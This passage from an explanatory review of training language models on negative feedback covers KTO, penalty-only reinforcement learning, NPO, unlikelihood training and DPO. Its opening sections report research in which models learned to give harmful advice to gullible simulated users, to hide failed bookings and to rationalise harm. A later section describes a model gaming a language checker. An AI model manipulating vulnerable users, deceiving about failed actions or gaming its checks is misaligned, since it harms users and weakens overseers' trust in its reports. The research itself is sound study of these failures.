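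A reader of the blog post suggested including each user's stored profile in such tests. The researchers replied that this would probably catch some but not all of the harmful behaviour. Meta later found that user profiles made all 14 models it tested more likely to agree inappropriately, which is another reason to include them in the tests.

The model's written reasoning was not a reliable safeguard either. Although KTO training had not included any such reasoning, the therapy model nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme test, thousands of doctors were, according to the notes, certain that a drug would kill the user, yet only one of 20 responses advised against taking it. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", but acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at an answer.

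### Does the result depend on the set-up?

The researchers' instructions to the simulated users determined much of what the models learned. If a simulated user wants approval for overspending, a model trained on its ratings unsurprisingly learns to approve of it. The booking tool never works, and trying something risky always turns out well for the user in the short term. Williams and colleagues concede that these conditions are unrealistic. They say they wanted to find out whether manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how common it is.

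They also argue that their conclusion requires only a minority of real users to reward harmful replies, and the experiment with 2% gameable users supports this. People may reward such replies because they enjoy validation, because the harm comes later or because they can't see what the chatbot has done. Cheng and colleagues' experiments, in which people preferred replies that took their side, make the first reason more credible. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 suggests that real users' thumbs ratings can contribute to sycophancy, but OpenAI published no evidence that its model had targeted particular users.

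Real feedback is also much sparser and less consistent than in this experiment. An eighth of the simulated conversations received a label, whereas Meta's users gave hearts to about one message in a thousand. A small group of users who seldom react might produce too few examples for a model to learn from, especially if other users with similar profiles reward different behaviour. A company with hundreds of millions of users would have far more data, but the experiment doesn't show how much would be enough.

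Williams and colleagues did not test their models on real people because repeated rounds of deployment would have been expensive and, in these settings, ethically questionable. They point instead to a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to convince people that wrong answers were right. That study covered factual questions and programming, so it supports the general claim that training on feedback can teach models to mislead people, but not the finding about vulnerable users.

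Llama-3-8B was small even in 2024 and is far behind current assistants. The researchers also found that harmful behaviour increased in three Gemma 2 models from Google, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective, because the incentive comes from the feedback and not from KTO. But when they tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, the training was too unstable to increase the harm much further, so their prediction about longer interactions remains untested.

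### What later experiments found

Other researchers have since varied the model, the algorithm and the proportion of biased users. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) describes a similar KTO loop in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct became substantially less honest when nearly 40% of the users were biased. That experiment measured dishonesty in general, while Williams and colleagues looked separately at how their model treated gameable users. This finding is compatible with the 2% result because a model could treat a small group very badly and still do well on a general honesty test.

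The most direct follow-up complicates the expectation that larger models will be more harmful. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in versions of three of the four settings (all but booking). Half the users in each setting were gameable. They measured how much more harmful each model was towards gameable users than towards other users, then calculated the rank correlation between this gap and model size. A correlation of 1 would mean that the gap always increased with size, and −1 that it always decreased.

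| Setting | Correlation between model size and the harm gap |
|---|---|
| Therapy talk | −0.84 |
| Risky actions | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

To find out why therapy talk differed, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually made the risky-action setting more like therapy talk. They told the model that it was a therapist, described the gameable users as vulnerable and removed differences in writing style between the two groups. The correlation came close to the one in therapy talk only after all three changes. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit warning that someone is vulnerable, but they are also better at noticing and exploiting a tone that invites approval. Real users' gullibility is more likely to show in their tone than to be stated explicitly.

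Safety training, more than size, seems to explain why the larger models did better in therapy conversations. Two models with about 7 billion parameters and no safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which compared five answers to each prompt, so a model could learn a harmful reply only if it appeared among those five. They suggest that rare replies had more influence in the KTO experiment because it selected the highest-rated conversations from a large pool.

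Models could sometimes earn high ratings without harmful replies. Simulated users in the therapy and risky-action settings also gave higher ratings to replies that asked them questions, and some larger models earned high ratings in therapy conversations while remaining fairly safe. But users gave lower ratings to some of the responses a vulnerable person might need most: refusals, warnings and, in the same two settings, suggestions to see a professional.

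Most of the seven safety tests Eshuijs and colleagues examined did not predict which models would become harmful. The main exception was a sycophancy test, which correlated strongly with later harmful behavior in the risky-action setting but not in therapy talk. Testing the models' answers in the training settings before training also helped little. Some models showed no harmful targeting at the start but differed greatly by the end, so a developer would have to repeat the tests during training.

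Eshuijs and colleagues also relied on simulated users, whose ratings often differed from those of a second language model. The separate judge that measured harm broadly matched three human annotators, although it tended to rate the advice as less harmful. Both the original experiment and this follow-up used models much smaller than the most capable current assistants.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) also lists more direct ways researchers have explored to prevent deception, such as rewards that specifically target it and methods that use a model's monitoring of itself. In the booking setting, these methods would have to detect more than false confirmations, since a chatbot can also hide a failed booking by changing the subject.

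## Penalising wrong answers without showing the right one

Williams and colleagues' simulated users could give a thumbs-down to an honest answer. But in mathematics, the verdict is usually right because a program can compare the model's final answer with the known one. The verdict doesn't locate the mistake or provide the solution. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found that penalties for wrong answers alone improved a model's mathematics almost as much as combining them with rewards. But training on penalties alone tends to break down if it goes on too long. It also relies on a dependable checker and a model that already favours good alternatives, and both may be missing when training an assistant.

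### Two halves of one objective

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores each answer +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Zhu and colleagues split this into two losses and trained separate models on each:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{reward}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb E_x\!\!\sum_{y\ \text{right}}\!\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{penalty}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_x\!\!\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}}\!\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

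The symbol $\mathbb E_x$ means the average over problems. Lowering the first loss makes right answers more likely, and lowering the second makes wrong answers less likely.

Every answer is either right or wrong, so the total probability the model gives to right answers and the total it gives to wrong answers add up to 1. The penalty loss therefore equals the reward loss plus 1, and the two have the same gradient. If training could consider every possible answer at each step, rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones would have identical effects. In practice, the model writes only a few answers to each problem, and the two methods differ because of this sampling and the details of the update.

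### One step with three candidate tokens

Suppose that a model is about to complete "3 + 4 =" and gives "6" a probability of 0.5, "7" 0.3 and "2" 0.2. It computes these probabilities from a score for each token, called a logit. If the model picks token $s$ and gets a reward $R$ of +1 or −1, Zhu and colleagues' analysis changes the logit $z_v$ of each token $v$ in proportion to

$$\Delta z_v\;\propto\;\begin{cases} R\,\pi_s(1-\pi_s) & \text{if } v=s,\\ -R\,\pi_v\,\pi_s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

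Penalising "6" therefore lowers its logit by 0.25 and raises those of "7" and "2" by 0.15 and 0.10. The table shows the probabilities after a full step of this size.

| | "6" (wrong) | "7" (right) | "2" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After penalizing "6" | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| After rewarding "7" | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| After penalizing "2" | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

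The penalty for "6" raises the probability of the right answer almost as much as the reward does, but it also raises the probability of the wrong answer "2". The right answer gains more than "2" only because the model already gave it a higher probability. In the last row, however, the penalty for "2" mostly raises the probability of "6", the wrong answer the model already gave the highest probability.

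Together, the penalties for both wrong answers identify the right one. The penalty for "2" changes the logits of "6", "7" and "2" by +0.10, +0.06 and −0.16. Adding the changes from the penalty for "6" gives −0.15, +0.21 and −0.06, the same changes that the reward for "7" produces. The model can therefore learn the right answer by elimination, provided that it tries the wrong ones often enough for the checker to reject them.

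When there are several right answers, rewarding one can make the others less likely. In Zhu and colleagues' illustration, "2" might begin another valid solution. Rewarding "7" would then make "2" less likely, whereas penalising "6" would make "2" more likely.

As with "Eisenhower" in the Normandy answer, the factor $1-\pi_s$ keeps penalties small for tokens the model is almost certain of.

### Counting success over several attempts

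Zhu and colleagues measured performance with pass@$k$, the proportion of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a problem and $c$ are right, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. With two right answers in eight attempts, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 79%.

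Pass@$k$ distinguishes models that score the same on a single attempt. One model might have a 50% chance of solving any problem, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with eight attempts the first reaches 99.6% and the second stays at 50%. A high pass@$k$ at large $k$ therefore shows that the model still tries different approaches.

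### What rewards and penalties each achieved

The researchers trained two open models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on the 7,500 competition maths problems in the MATH training set. Each round used 1,024 problems with eight attempts at each. One version of each model learned only from right attempts and another only from wrong ones, while versions trained with PPO and GRPO learned from both. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B as percentages. AIME 2025 is a harder competition.

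| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@16 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Reweighted | 76.6 | 92.4 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

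On MATH, penalties alone raised pass@1 by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 13.1 for GRPO. The paper reports that penalties improved pass@$k$ at every $k$ up to 256, but at 256 attempts the model only equalled the original on MATH and on AMC23, another competition set. It did better on AIME 2025, but its lead at 256 attempts amounts to just two of the 30 problems.

Training with rewards alone raised pass@1 but reduced the benefit of further attempts. According to the paper, the model trained this way scored below the original when $k$, the number of attempts, was above 8. In the paper's figures, the two models' scores cross at four attempts on MATH and eight on AMC23. On AIME 2025, the scores stayed within a percentage point of each other from 8 to 128 attempts.

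Sampling explains much of this difference. When one of several valid methods appears among the eight attempts, rewarding it makes it more likely and all the others less likely, so it is more likely to appear and be rewarded again in the next round. Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible tokens, fell quickly during training with rewards alone but stayed close to the original model's with penalties alone.

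The researchers switched off Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. Rewards alone did not improve it, and its pass@$k$ fell significantly on MATH and AMC23. Penalties alone took it to 94.0% on MATH with one attempt, close to its 94.5% with the reasoning mode on. The penalties evidently brought out an ability the model already had. This fits the token example, because a penalty can only shift probability to alternatives that the model already gives a reasonable probability.

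The benefit to pass@256 matters less for an assistant, because a user normally reads one answer. Variety still helps developers who can generate many answers and have a program select the right one, or who need varied attempts for further training.

### A small reward for stability

Performance declined noticeably when Zhu and colleagues continued penalty-only training for hundreds of updates. They proposed keeping the rewards but multiplying them by a small number, $\lambda$:

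$$\mathcal L=\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{reward}}+\mathcal L_{\text{penalty}}.$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, a right answer counts a tenth as much as a wrong one. This version, labelled "Reweighted" in the table, had the best or joint-best pass@$k$ on MATH for every $k$ up to 64 and did not show the same decline. The researchers also suggested using penalties alone as a warm-up before ordinary reinforcement learning.

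The experiments used only Qwen models, which were already strong at mathematics, and scored answers only as right or wrong. A model with less knowledge may not have a good alternative when training penalises its most likely answer.

### When the push does not fade

The formula for the token example contains the factor $\pi_s$, so a penalty weakens as the wrong answer becomes rare. Many methods instead penalize the logarithm of the probability, which lowers the penalized token's logit in proportion to $1-\pi_s$. When the probability of "6" falls from 0.5 to 0.01, this factor rises from 0.5 to 0.99, so the penalty almost doubles.

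The models that Zhu and colleagues trained also received nearly this full push whenever they produced a rare wrong token, because the training loss divided each token's new probability by its old one. But the pushes became less frequent as the token became rarer. A model that learns from fresh attempts produces a token with probability 0.01 about once in a hundred tries, so the push averages only 0.0099 per try. A developer who trains repeatedly on a stored file of bad answers, such as old answers that users rated thumbs-down, applies the full 0.99 every time.

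Lowering a logit from −50 to −500 has no practical effect on a probability that is already close to zero. But the model computes all its logits with shared parameters, so these updates can damage its other answers. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in models being trained to forget part of their training data. The usual method, gradient ascent, raises the model's prediction loss on the unwanted text. The model forgot some of the text at first, but its general ability then fell to zero and it wrote gibberish.

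An earlier method avoids the problem by using a different loss. Language models of the late 2010s often got stuck repeating a phrase, and Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, penalized the repeated tokens with

$$\mathcal L_{\text{UL}}=-\sum_{c\in\mathcal C}\log\big(1-p_\theta(c\mid x_{<t})\big),$$

where $\mathcal C$ is the set of unwanted tokens at that point in the text. For a single unwanted token, the push on its logit is proportional to its own probability $p$. The table compares the methods, leaving out the sign and any constant multiplier.

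| Probability of the penalized token | Log-probability penalty, $1-p$ | Unlikelihood, $p$ | Average over fresh attempts, $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

Unlikelihood training gives the largest penalties to tokens that the model rates as most probable. This is useful if the developer knows which tokens are wrong. Welleck and colleagues did, because they were penalising repetition, which a program can find. If a developer applied the same training to every word of an answer that got a thumbs-down, it would penalise a high-probability word such as "Eisenhower" more than a lower-probability one such as "Thursday", even if only "Thursday" was wrong.

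Welleck and colleagues alternated these penalties with ordinary training on Wikipedia text, so the model still had good examples to learn from. When the model always chose the most likely next word, the share of repeated four-word sequences in its output fell from 44.2% to 5.8%, compared with 0.6% in human writing. The final stage of training took only 1,500 updates. The model's ability to predict the next word hardly changed, and crowdworkers preferred its text to the original model's in 82% of comparisons when both models used a more elaborate search for likely text.

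### Negative preference optimization

For whole answers, Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO). They derived it from a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers by removing the better one. NPO compares the model in training with a fixed reference model, as KTO does, and its loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb E\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

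Its gradient is that of the log-probability penalty multiplied by a weight,

$$W=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

The weight is 1 at the start, when the two models give the answer the same probability, and approaches zero as the unwanted answer becomes less likely. With $\beta=0.1$, a 100-token answer whose tokens have each become 18% less likely has a weight of 0.24. A smaller $\beta$ makes the weight fall more slowly, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. The effect of a thumbs-down in KTO fades for a similar reason.

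Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simple logistic model, the distance the parameters move grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. NPO therefore slows the drift without stopping it. They also tested NPO on Llama-2-7B-chat, after training the model on question-and-answer profiles of 200 invented authors. The model then had to behave as if it had never seen some of those profiles. When it had to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with continued training on the other profiles passed a statistical test of this while largely keeping the model's general ability.

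When asked about an author it had been trained to forget, the model answered fluently in the usual format but gave false details. That was acceptable because the aim was to remove information. An assistant penalised for naming the wrong weekday can likewise learn to name another wrong weekday just as fluently. Training models to give a fixed replacement, such as "I don't know", caused a different problem, because they often gave the same reply to common-sense questions.

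### Unstable penalties in recent reinforcement learning

Training on fresh attempts reduces the danger of a penalty that doesn't fade, but doesn't remove it. To save computation, developers usually make several updates on each batch of answers, so the later updates use answers written by an earlier version of the model. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that penalty-only training quickly raised a 3-billion-parameter model's reward and then caused it to collapse.

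They distinguish penalties by whether the token's probability was above or below a threshold, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of all candidate tokens. In the token example, the threshold is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Penalising a token above it, such as "6", spreads probability more evenly. Penalising one below it, such as "2", usually concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. Repeated often enough, penalties above the threshold produced random, irrelevant text. Penalties below it often helped at first but eventually produced repetitive text.

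A common safeguard is to limit or discard updates to tokens whose probability has changed a lot since the model wrote them. In one experiment by YSS and colleagues, making this limit stricter for penalties led to collapse, because it mostly removed penalties for unlikely tokens and kept the penalties that spread probability. Their method, WAPO, uses only answers that score above their group's average. It remained stable in all their tests, on both mathematics and questions that require several searches. On the search questions, it beat the next-best stable method by 3.2 to 10.6% in the four comparisons they highlight.

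WAPO also kept a high pass@$k$, which seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues' result for rewards alone. WAPO's weighting of rewards probably explains part of the difference. Suppose a model solves an easy problem in seven of eight attempts and a hard one in one of eight. Zhu and colleagues' rewards-only version gives every right answer +1, so the easy problem gets seven times as much reward in total. In its simplest form, WAPO multiplies each reward by the proportion of attempts that failed. Each right answer to the easy problem then gets 0.125 and the one right answer to the hard problem gets 0.875, so the totals are equal and the model gains less from repeating what it can already do.

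The comparisons also differ, since Zhu and colleagues asked whether training made the original model worse at large $k$, while YSS and colleagues mainly compared WAPO with other training methods. WAPO was also weaker in some tests. After training on other mathematics problems with WAPO, Qwen3-4B solved 36 to 38% of AIME 2025 problems with one attempt, against 45% with GRPO. With 32 attempts, WAPO did better, at 76.7% against 70.0%. Under WAPO, the model also learns nothing from a problem it never solves, whereas penalties at least discourage the wrong answers it has tried.

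Other recent papers agree that penalties can be unstable, but they recommend different remedies:

- *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) describes two runs with identical settings that gave penalties more weight than rewards. One stayed fairly stable and the other collapsed after about 78 steps, so a single successful run is weak evidence that a method is safe.
- *R³L* (2026) attributes instability to batches with many more failures than successes, particularly when the model still gives the failed answers a high probability.
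- *Rewards as Labels* (2026) treats right and wrong as categories to learn and puts a strict upper limit on the gradient from wrong answers.
- *CARM* (2026) looks at answers whose probabilities have changed too much since the model wrote them. It reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 discards these only if they are negative samples. In its own test on Qwen3.5-9B, discarding outdated right answers as well gave 75.6% on AIME problems, compared with 60.3% for discarding only the negative ones.

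The last result suggests that some instability comes from outdated answers, whether right or wrong. Penalties still need particular care, because Zhu et al. and YSS et al. both saw models get worse when they trained on penalties alone for too long.

### Right steps in wrong answers

A wrong solution may be mostly sound. Long solutions often contain checks, corrections and changes of approach that are worth copying even when the result is wrong. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 19,000 solutions with wrong final answers. It then solved 41.7% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 52.8% after fine-tuning on the same number of right solutions and 10.0% for the standard instruction-trained version. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) found that small models trained on wrong answers sometimes did better on unfamiliar subjects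 than models trained on right ones.

Penalizing every token of such a solution also discourages these habits. Yang and colleagues therefore divided wrong solutions into steps. An LLM judge and a model trained to assess reasoning then marked each step. If both marked a step right, training reduced its penalty or rewarded it. This worked better than methods that penalized every part of a wrong solution equally. Further fine-tuning on right answers alone made a model that had already learned from many worked solutions 7.5% worse on AIME 2024.

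The step marks show roughly where the error is, which a final score cannot do, but they don't supply the correct step. They also add a source of error, because the judge's opinion of a step is less reliable than a comparison of final answers.

### When the checker is wrong or missing

Automatic checks are not fully reliable even in mathematics and programming, where answers are called "verifiable". *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that programs for checking mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the answer, and that faulty code can pass a limited set of tests.

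A checker's occasional random mistakes tend to average out, but consistent ones can teach the model something unintended. In an experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the checker rejected every answer written in English, even the right ones. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo, another open model, learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both then improved at the task, since a right answer could now earn a reward.

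Users can make consistent mistakes too. If they regularly give bad news a thumbs-down, as in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment, a model can avoid penalties by no longer reporting bad news. Penalising an answer leads to a good replacement only if the answer was wrong and the model already leans towards a better one.

A developer who has no way to check a model's answers can treat its most common answer as the right one. This works for a while, because a model's errors often vary more than its right answers. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), this method raised the accuracy of Qwen3-14B-Base from 76.3% to 79.8%, but accuracy fell to 75.1% by the end of training. It stayed at about 80% when the model was trained on its reasoning but not on the tokens of its final answer, which made it harder for the model to reinforce its own mistakes.

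Most conversations don't have a final answer to check, so developers use reward models, which score responses instead of marking them right or wrong. Zhu and colleagues point out that training often subtracts the batch's average score, so the same response can be rewarded in one batch and penalised in another. A response can therefore be penalised without being wrong, because others in its batch scored better.

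### Verdicts on a named rule

Human verdicts can be easier to interpret when people are asked more specific questions. DeepMind's Sparrow, a dialogue agent from 2022, learned partly from judgments about individual rules, such as not pretending to be human. People tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule and then judged whether it had. DeepMind used these judgments to train a model to predict violations, and combined that model's predictions with people's general preferences during reinforcement learning.

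A verdict that a reply broke a particular rule gives a developer much more information than a thumbs-down, because it identifies the kind of fault. It doesn't identify the offending words or supply a better reply. It also depends on whether the person can recognize a violation. Anyone can see that a chatbot has claimed to have a family, but a rule against false statements is much harder to apply without looking things up.

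Many developers now use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that an LLM judge applies to each response. A rubric for the Normandy answer might require the right date, the right weekday, all five beaches and a clear account. If the criteria have equal weights, an answer that gets only the weekday wrong scores 0.75, and so does one that only leaves out a beach. The judge's results show which criterion each answer failed, but this information is lost when the developer combines them into one score.

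A criterion can include the right answer, for instance "says that the landings began on a Tuesday". The judge then doesn't have to supply the weekday itself, which makes its verdict more reliable. The model in training still receives only a number. It could reach "Tuesday" by elimination, since there are only seven weekdays and it probably already has a reasonable chance of answering "Tuesday". Elimination is much less practical for advice to someone whose business is failing, because such advice can be wrong in too many ways to rule out one by one.

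Without a reference answer, the judge must rely on its own knowledge. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) proposes learned verification for tasks that lack one, with a reward based only on the prompt and the response. According to the paper, exact checks succeed partly because the model in training can't directly manipulate them. A learned judge is more vulnerable because it may accept a response that is persuasive but wrong.

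Another weakness of rules that only prohibit things is that a model can often satisfy them by saying less. If the only criterion is to avoid unsafe medical advice, a model that refuses every health question is never penalised. A rubric can counter this by also listing what a good response must contain, such as the symptoms that call for urgent care. A refusal would fail that criterion, and a response that included those symptoms could earn a reward if the model produced one during training.

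## Pairing a wrong answer with its correction

A penalty for a wrong answer leaves the model to find a better one. A developer who also has the right answer can train on the two as a pair, often with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the right answer more likely relative to the wrong one. If the answers differ only in the error, training concentrates on the error. But DPO can make the right answer less likely, as long as the wrong answer's probability falls further. Corrections take effort to write, and some contain information that the model could not have had.

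### How DPO compares two answers

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. It needs no separate reward model, and the model doesn't have to write new answers during training. Each example consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The loss for one pair is

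$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big).$$

The symbols $r_\theta$, $\sigma$ and $\beta$ mean the same as in KTO, so $r_\theta(x,y)$ is an answer's log-probability under the current model minus its log-probability under the fixed reference model. Training usually starts from the reference model, so both terms start at zero and the loss starts at $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69.

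The formula follows from the Bradley-Terry model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a policy trained to maximize a reward while staying close to its reference implies a reward for every answer of $\beta r_\theta(x,y)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Calculating that term would mean summing over every possible answer, but Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels. This reduces the computation DPO needs, but it also means that the loss depends only on that difference, not on how likely either answer is.

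The update has the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r_\theta(x,y_l)-r_\theta(x,y_w)\,]\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big).$$

The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the gap grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without it. In their tests, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing text and answering in a single turn.

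### Two ways to pair the wrong weekday

Suppose the rejected answer is the account of the Normandy landings that gives the day as Thursday, and another model wrote the preferred answer from scratch. The preferred answer has the right day, but it is also shorter, opens with a friendly remark and leaves out Eisenhower. DPO makes every word of the preferred answer more likely and every word of the rejected one less likely. Nothing in the pair identifies the weekday as the reason for the preference, so the model may learn to be brief and friendly.

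If the preferred answer is the original with "Thursday" changed to "Tuesday", the words before the weekday have the same probability in both answers, so their terms cancel exactly. The words after it follow slightly different text, so their terms nearly cancel. The update therefore has almost no effect on "Eisenhower" and "Juno", which a thumbs-down penalizes along with the weekday. At the weekday itself, the update raises the logit of "Tuesday", lowers that of "Thursday" by the same amount and leaves the other five days unchanged. Penalizing "Thursday" alone would have raised the logits of all six other days.

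Training on either pair can reach the same loss but change the model in different ways. Suppose the model gives "Thursday" a probability of 0.4 and "Tuesday" 0.3, and $\beta$ is 0.1. With the one-word pair, raising the logit for "Tuesday" by 3 and lowering the logit for "Thursday" by 3 brings the probability of "Tuesday" to 0.95 and lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.44. If the unrelated answers have 60 tokens each, the loss falls by the same amount when each token of the preferred answer becomes about 5% more likely and each token of the rejected one about 5% less likely. The probability of "Thursday" then drops only from 0.40 to 0.38.

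The one-word pair has a drawback too, because training can keep pushing the two logits apart long after the model has learned the day. When "Tuesday" reaches a probability of 0.95, the push still has 71% of its original strength, since a single word has to produce the whole gap. A larger $\beta$ makes the push fade sooner.

### When the right answer becomes less likely

Suppose the right and wrong answers both start with a log-probability of −10, and training lowers the right one to −12 and the wrong one to −15. With $\beta=0.1$, the scaled gap is $0.1\times(-2+5)=0.3$, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.55, even though the right answer is about a seventh as likely as before. The loss would be the same if the right answer had risen to −8 and the wrong one had fallen to −11.

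Researchers call this fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement". It arises because the model computes all its logits from shared parameters. The logit arithmetic for the weekday can't produce it, since that update raises the logit of "Tuesday" directly. In a simplified example, a model's internal state is a single number, and raising that number by 1 changes the logit of "Never" by −2, "No" by −1 and "Yes" by +1. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" raises the number, because the logit of "Never" then falls faster than that of "No", but this also raises the logit of "Yes".

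| Increase in the internal state | "Never" | "No" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.13 | 0.87 |

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observed this in real models in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They used DPO to train small open models on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When OLMo-1B was trained with "No" as the preferred answer and "Never" as the rejected one, the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. When Llama-3-8B was trained with "Sure" preferred over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely. In other cases the shift was harmless because the probability went to variants of the preferred word, such as "yes" without the capital.

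The same thing happened in training meant to make models refuse unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues had a model write two replies to each request and marked a refusal as preferred over a reply that complied. But these models already refused most such requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both replies were refusals. DPO made the preferred refusals less likely and compliant replies more likely. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

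Pairs that the model represents similarly caused the most displacement, which seems to count against one-word corrections. The researchers measured similarity with the score

$$\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2,$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are sums of the model's hidden states (the vectors from which it computes logits) over the tokens of each answer. A one-word correction has nearly equal sums, so it scores close to zero. Pairs with a much longer rejected answer tend to score higher, and pairs that the model represents very differently score lower. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

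That is only partly reassuring, because "No" and "Never" are also a one-word pair, and the preferred word became less likely in every run of that experiment. But in the examples the paper lists, the preferred word started with a probability of at least 0.65, so the model had little left to learn. "Tuesday" starts at 0.3, so it has more room to rise, and a developer can stop training once it has risen.

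### Keeping the right answer likely

One remedy is to discard the pairs with high similarity scores. When Razin and colleagues kept only the lowest-scoring 5%, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that the rates dropped again. Discarding 85% of the data may be acceptable when a model has written both answers, but it is wasteful if people have written the corrections.

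Another remedy keeps all the pairs and adds an ordinary fine-tuning term for the preferred answer:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, the total in the example above starts at 1.69. It rises to 1.75 if the right answer moves to −12 and the wrong one to −15, but falls to 1.35 if they move to −8 and −11. The extra term separates these two outcomes, which have the same DPO loss. In the refusal experiments, it also prevented the drop, though filtering raised the refusal rate more.

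More recently, *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) tested the combined loss on pairs of a reply and the user's edited version. Llama 3.1 8B wrote summaries and emails, and a larger model simulated a user who edited them to suit hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a professional greeting. A thorough user applied every preference, and a partial user applied only some. The researchers then measured how much a thorough user still had to edit, relative to the reply's length.

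| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning on the edited reply | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Combined loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

With thoroughly edited summaries, DPO alone left the user with more to edit than no training at all, while the combined loss reduced editing by 78%. Displacement may explain DPO's failure. The combined loss hardly helped with partially edited emails, perhaps because of a poor choice of $\lambda$. Models trained with either method tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers trimmed the repetition before scoring.

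Fine-tuning alone worked much better with thorough edits to the summaries than with partial ones. It trains the model to reproduce the whole edited reply, including any faults the user left in, whereas DPO relies only on the edit being an improvement. If the user changes nothing, the pair contains the same text twice, so DPO's loss stays at 0.69 and the model learns nothing from it. Fine-tuning still makes the reply more likely.

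### Do revised pairs teach more?

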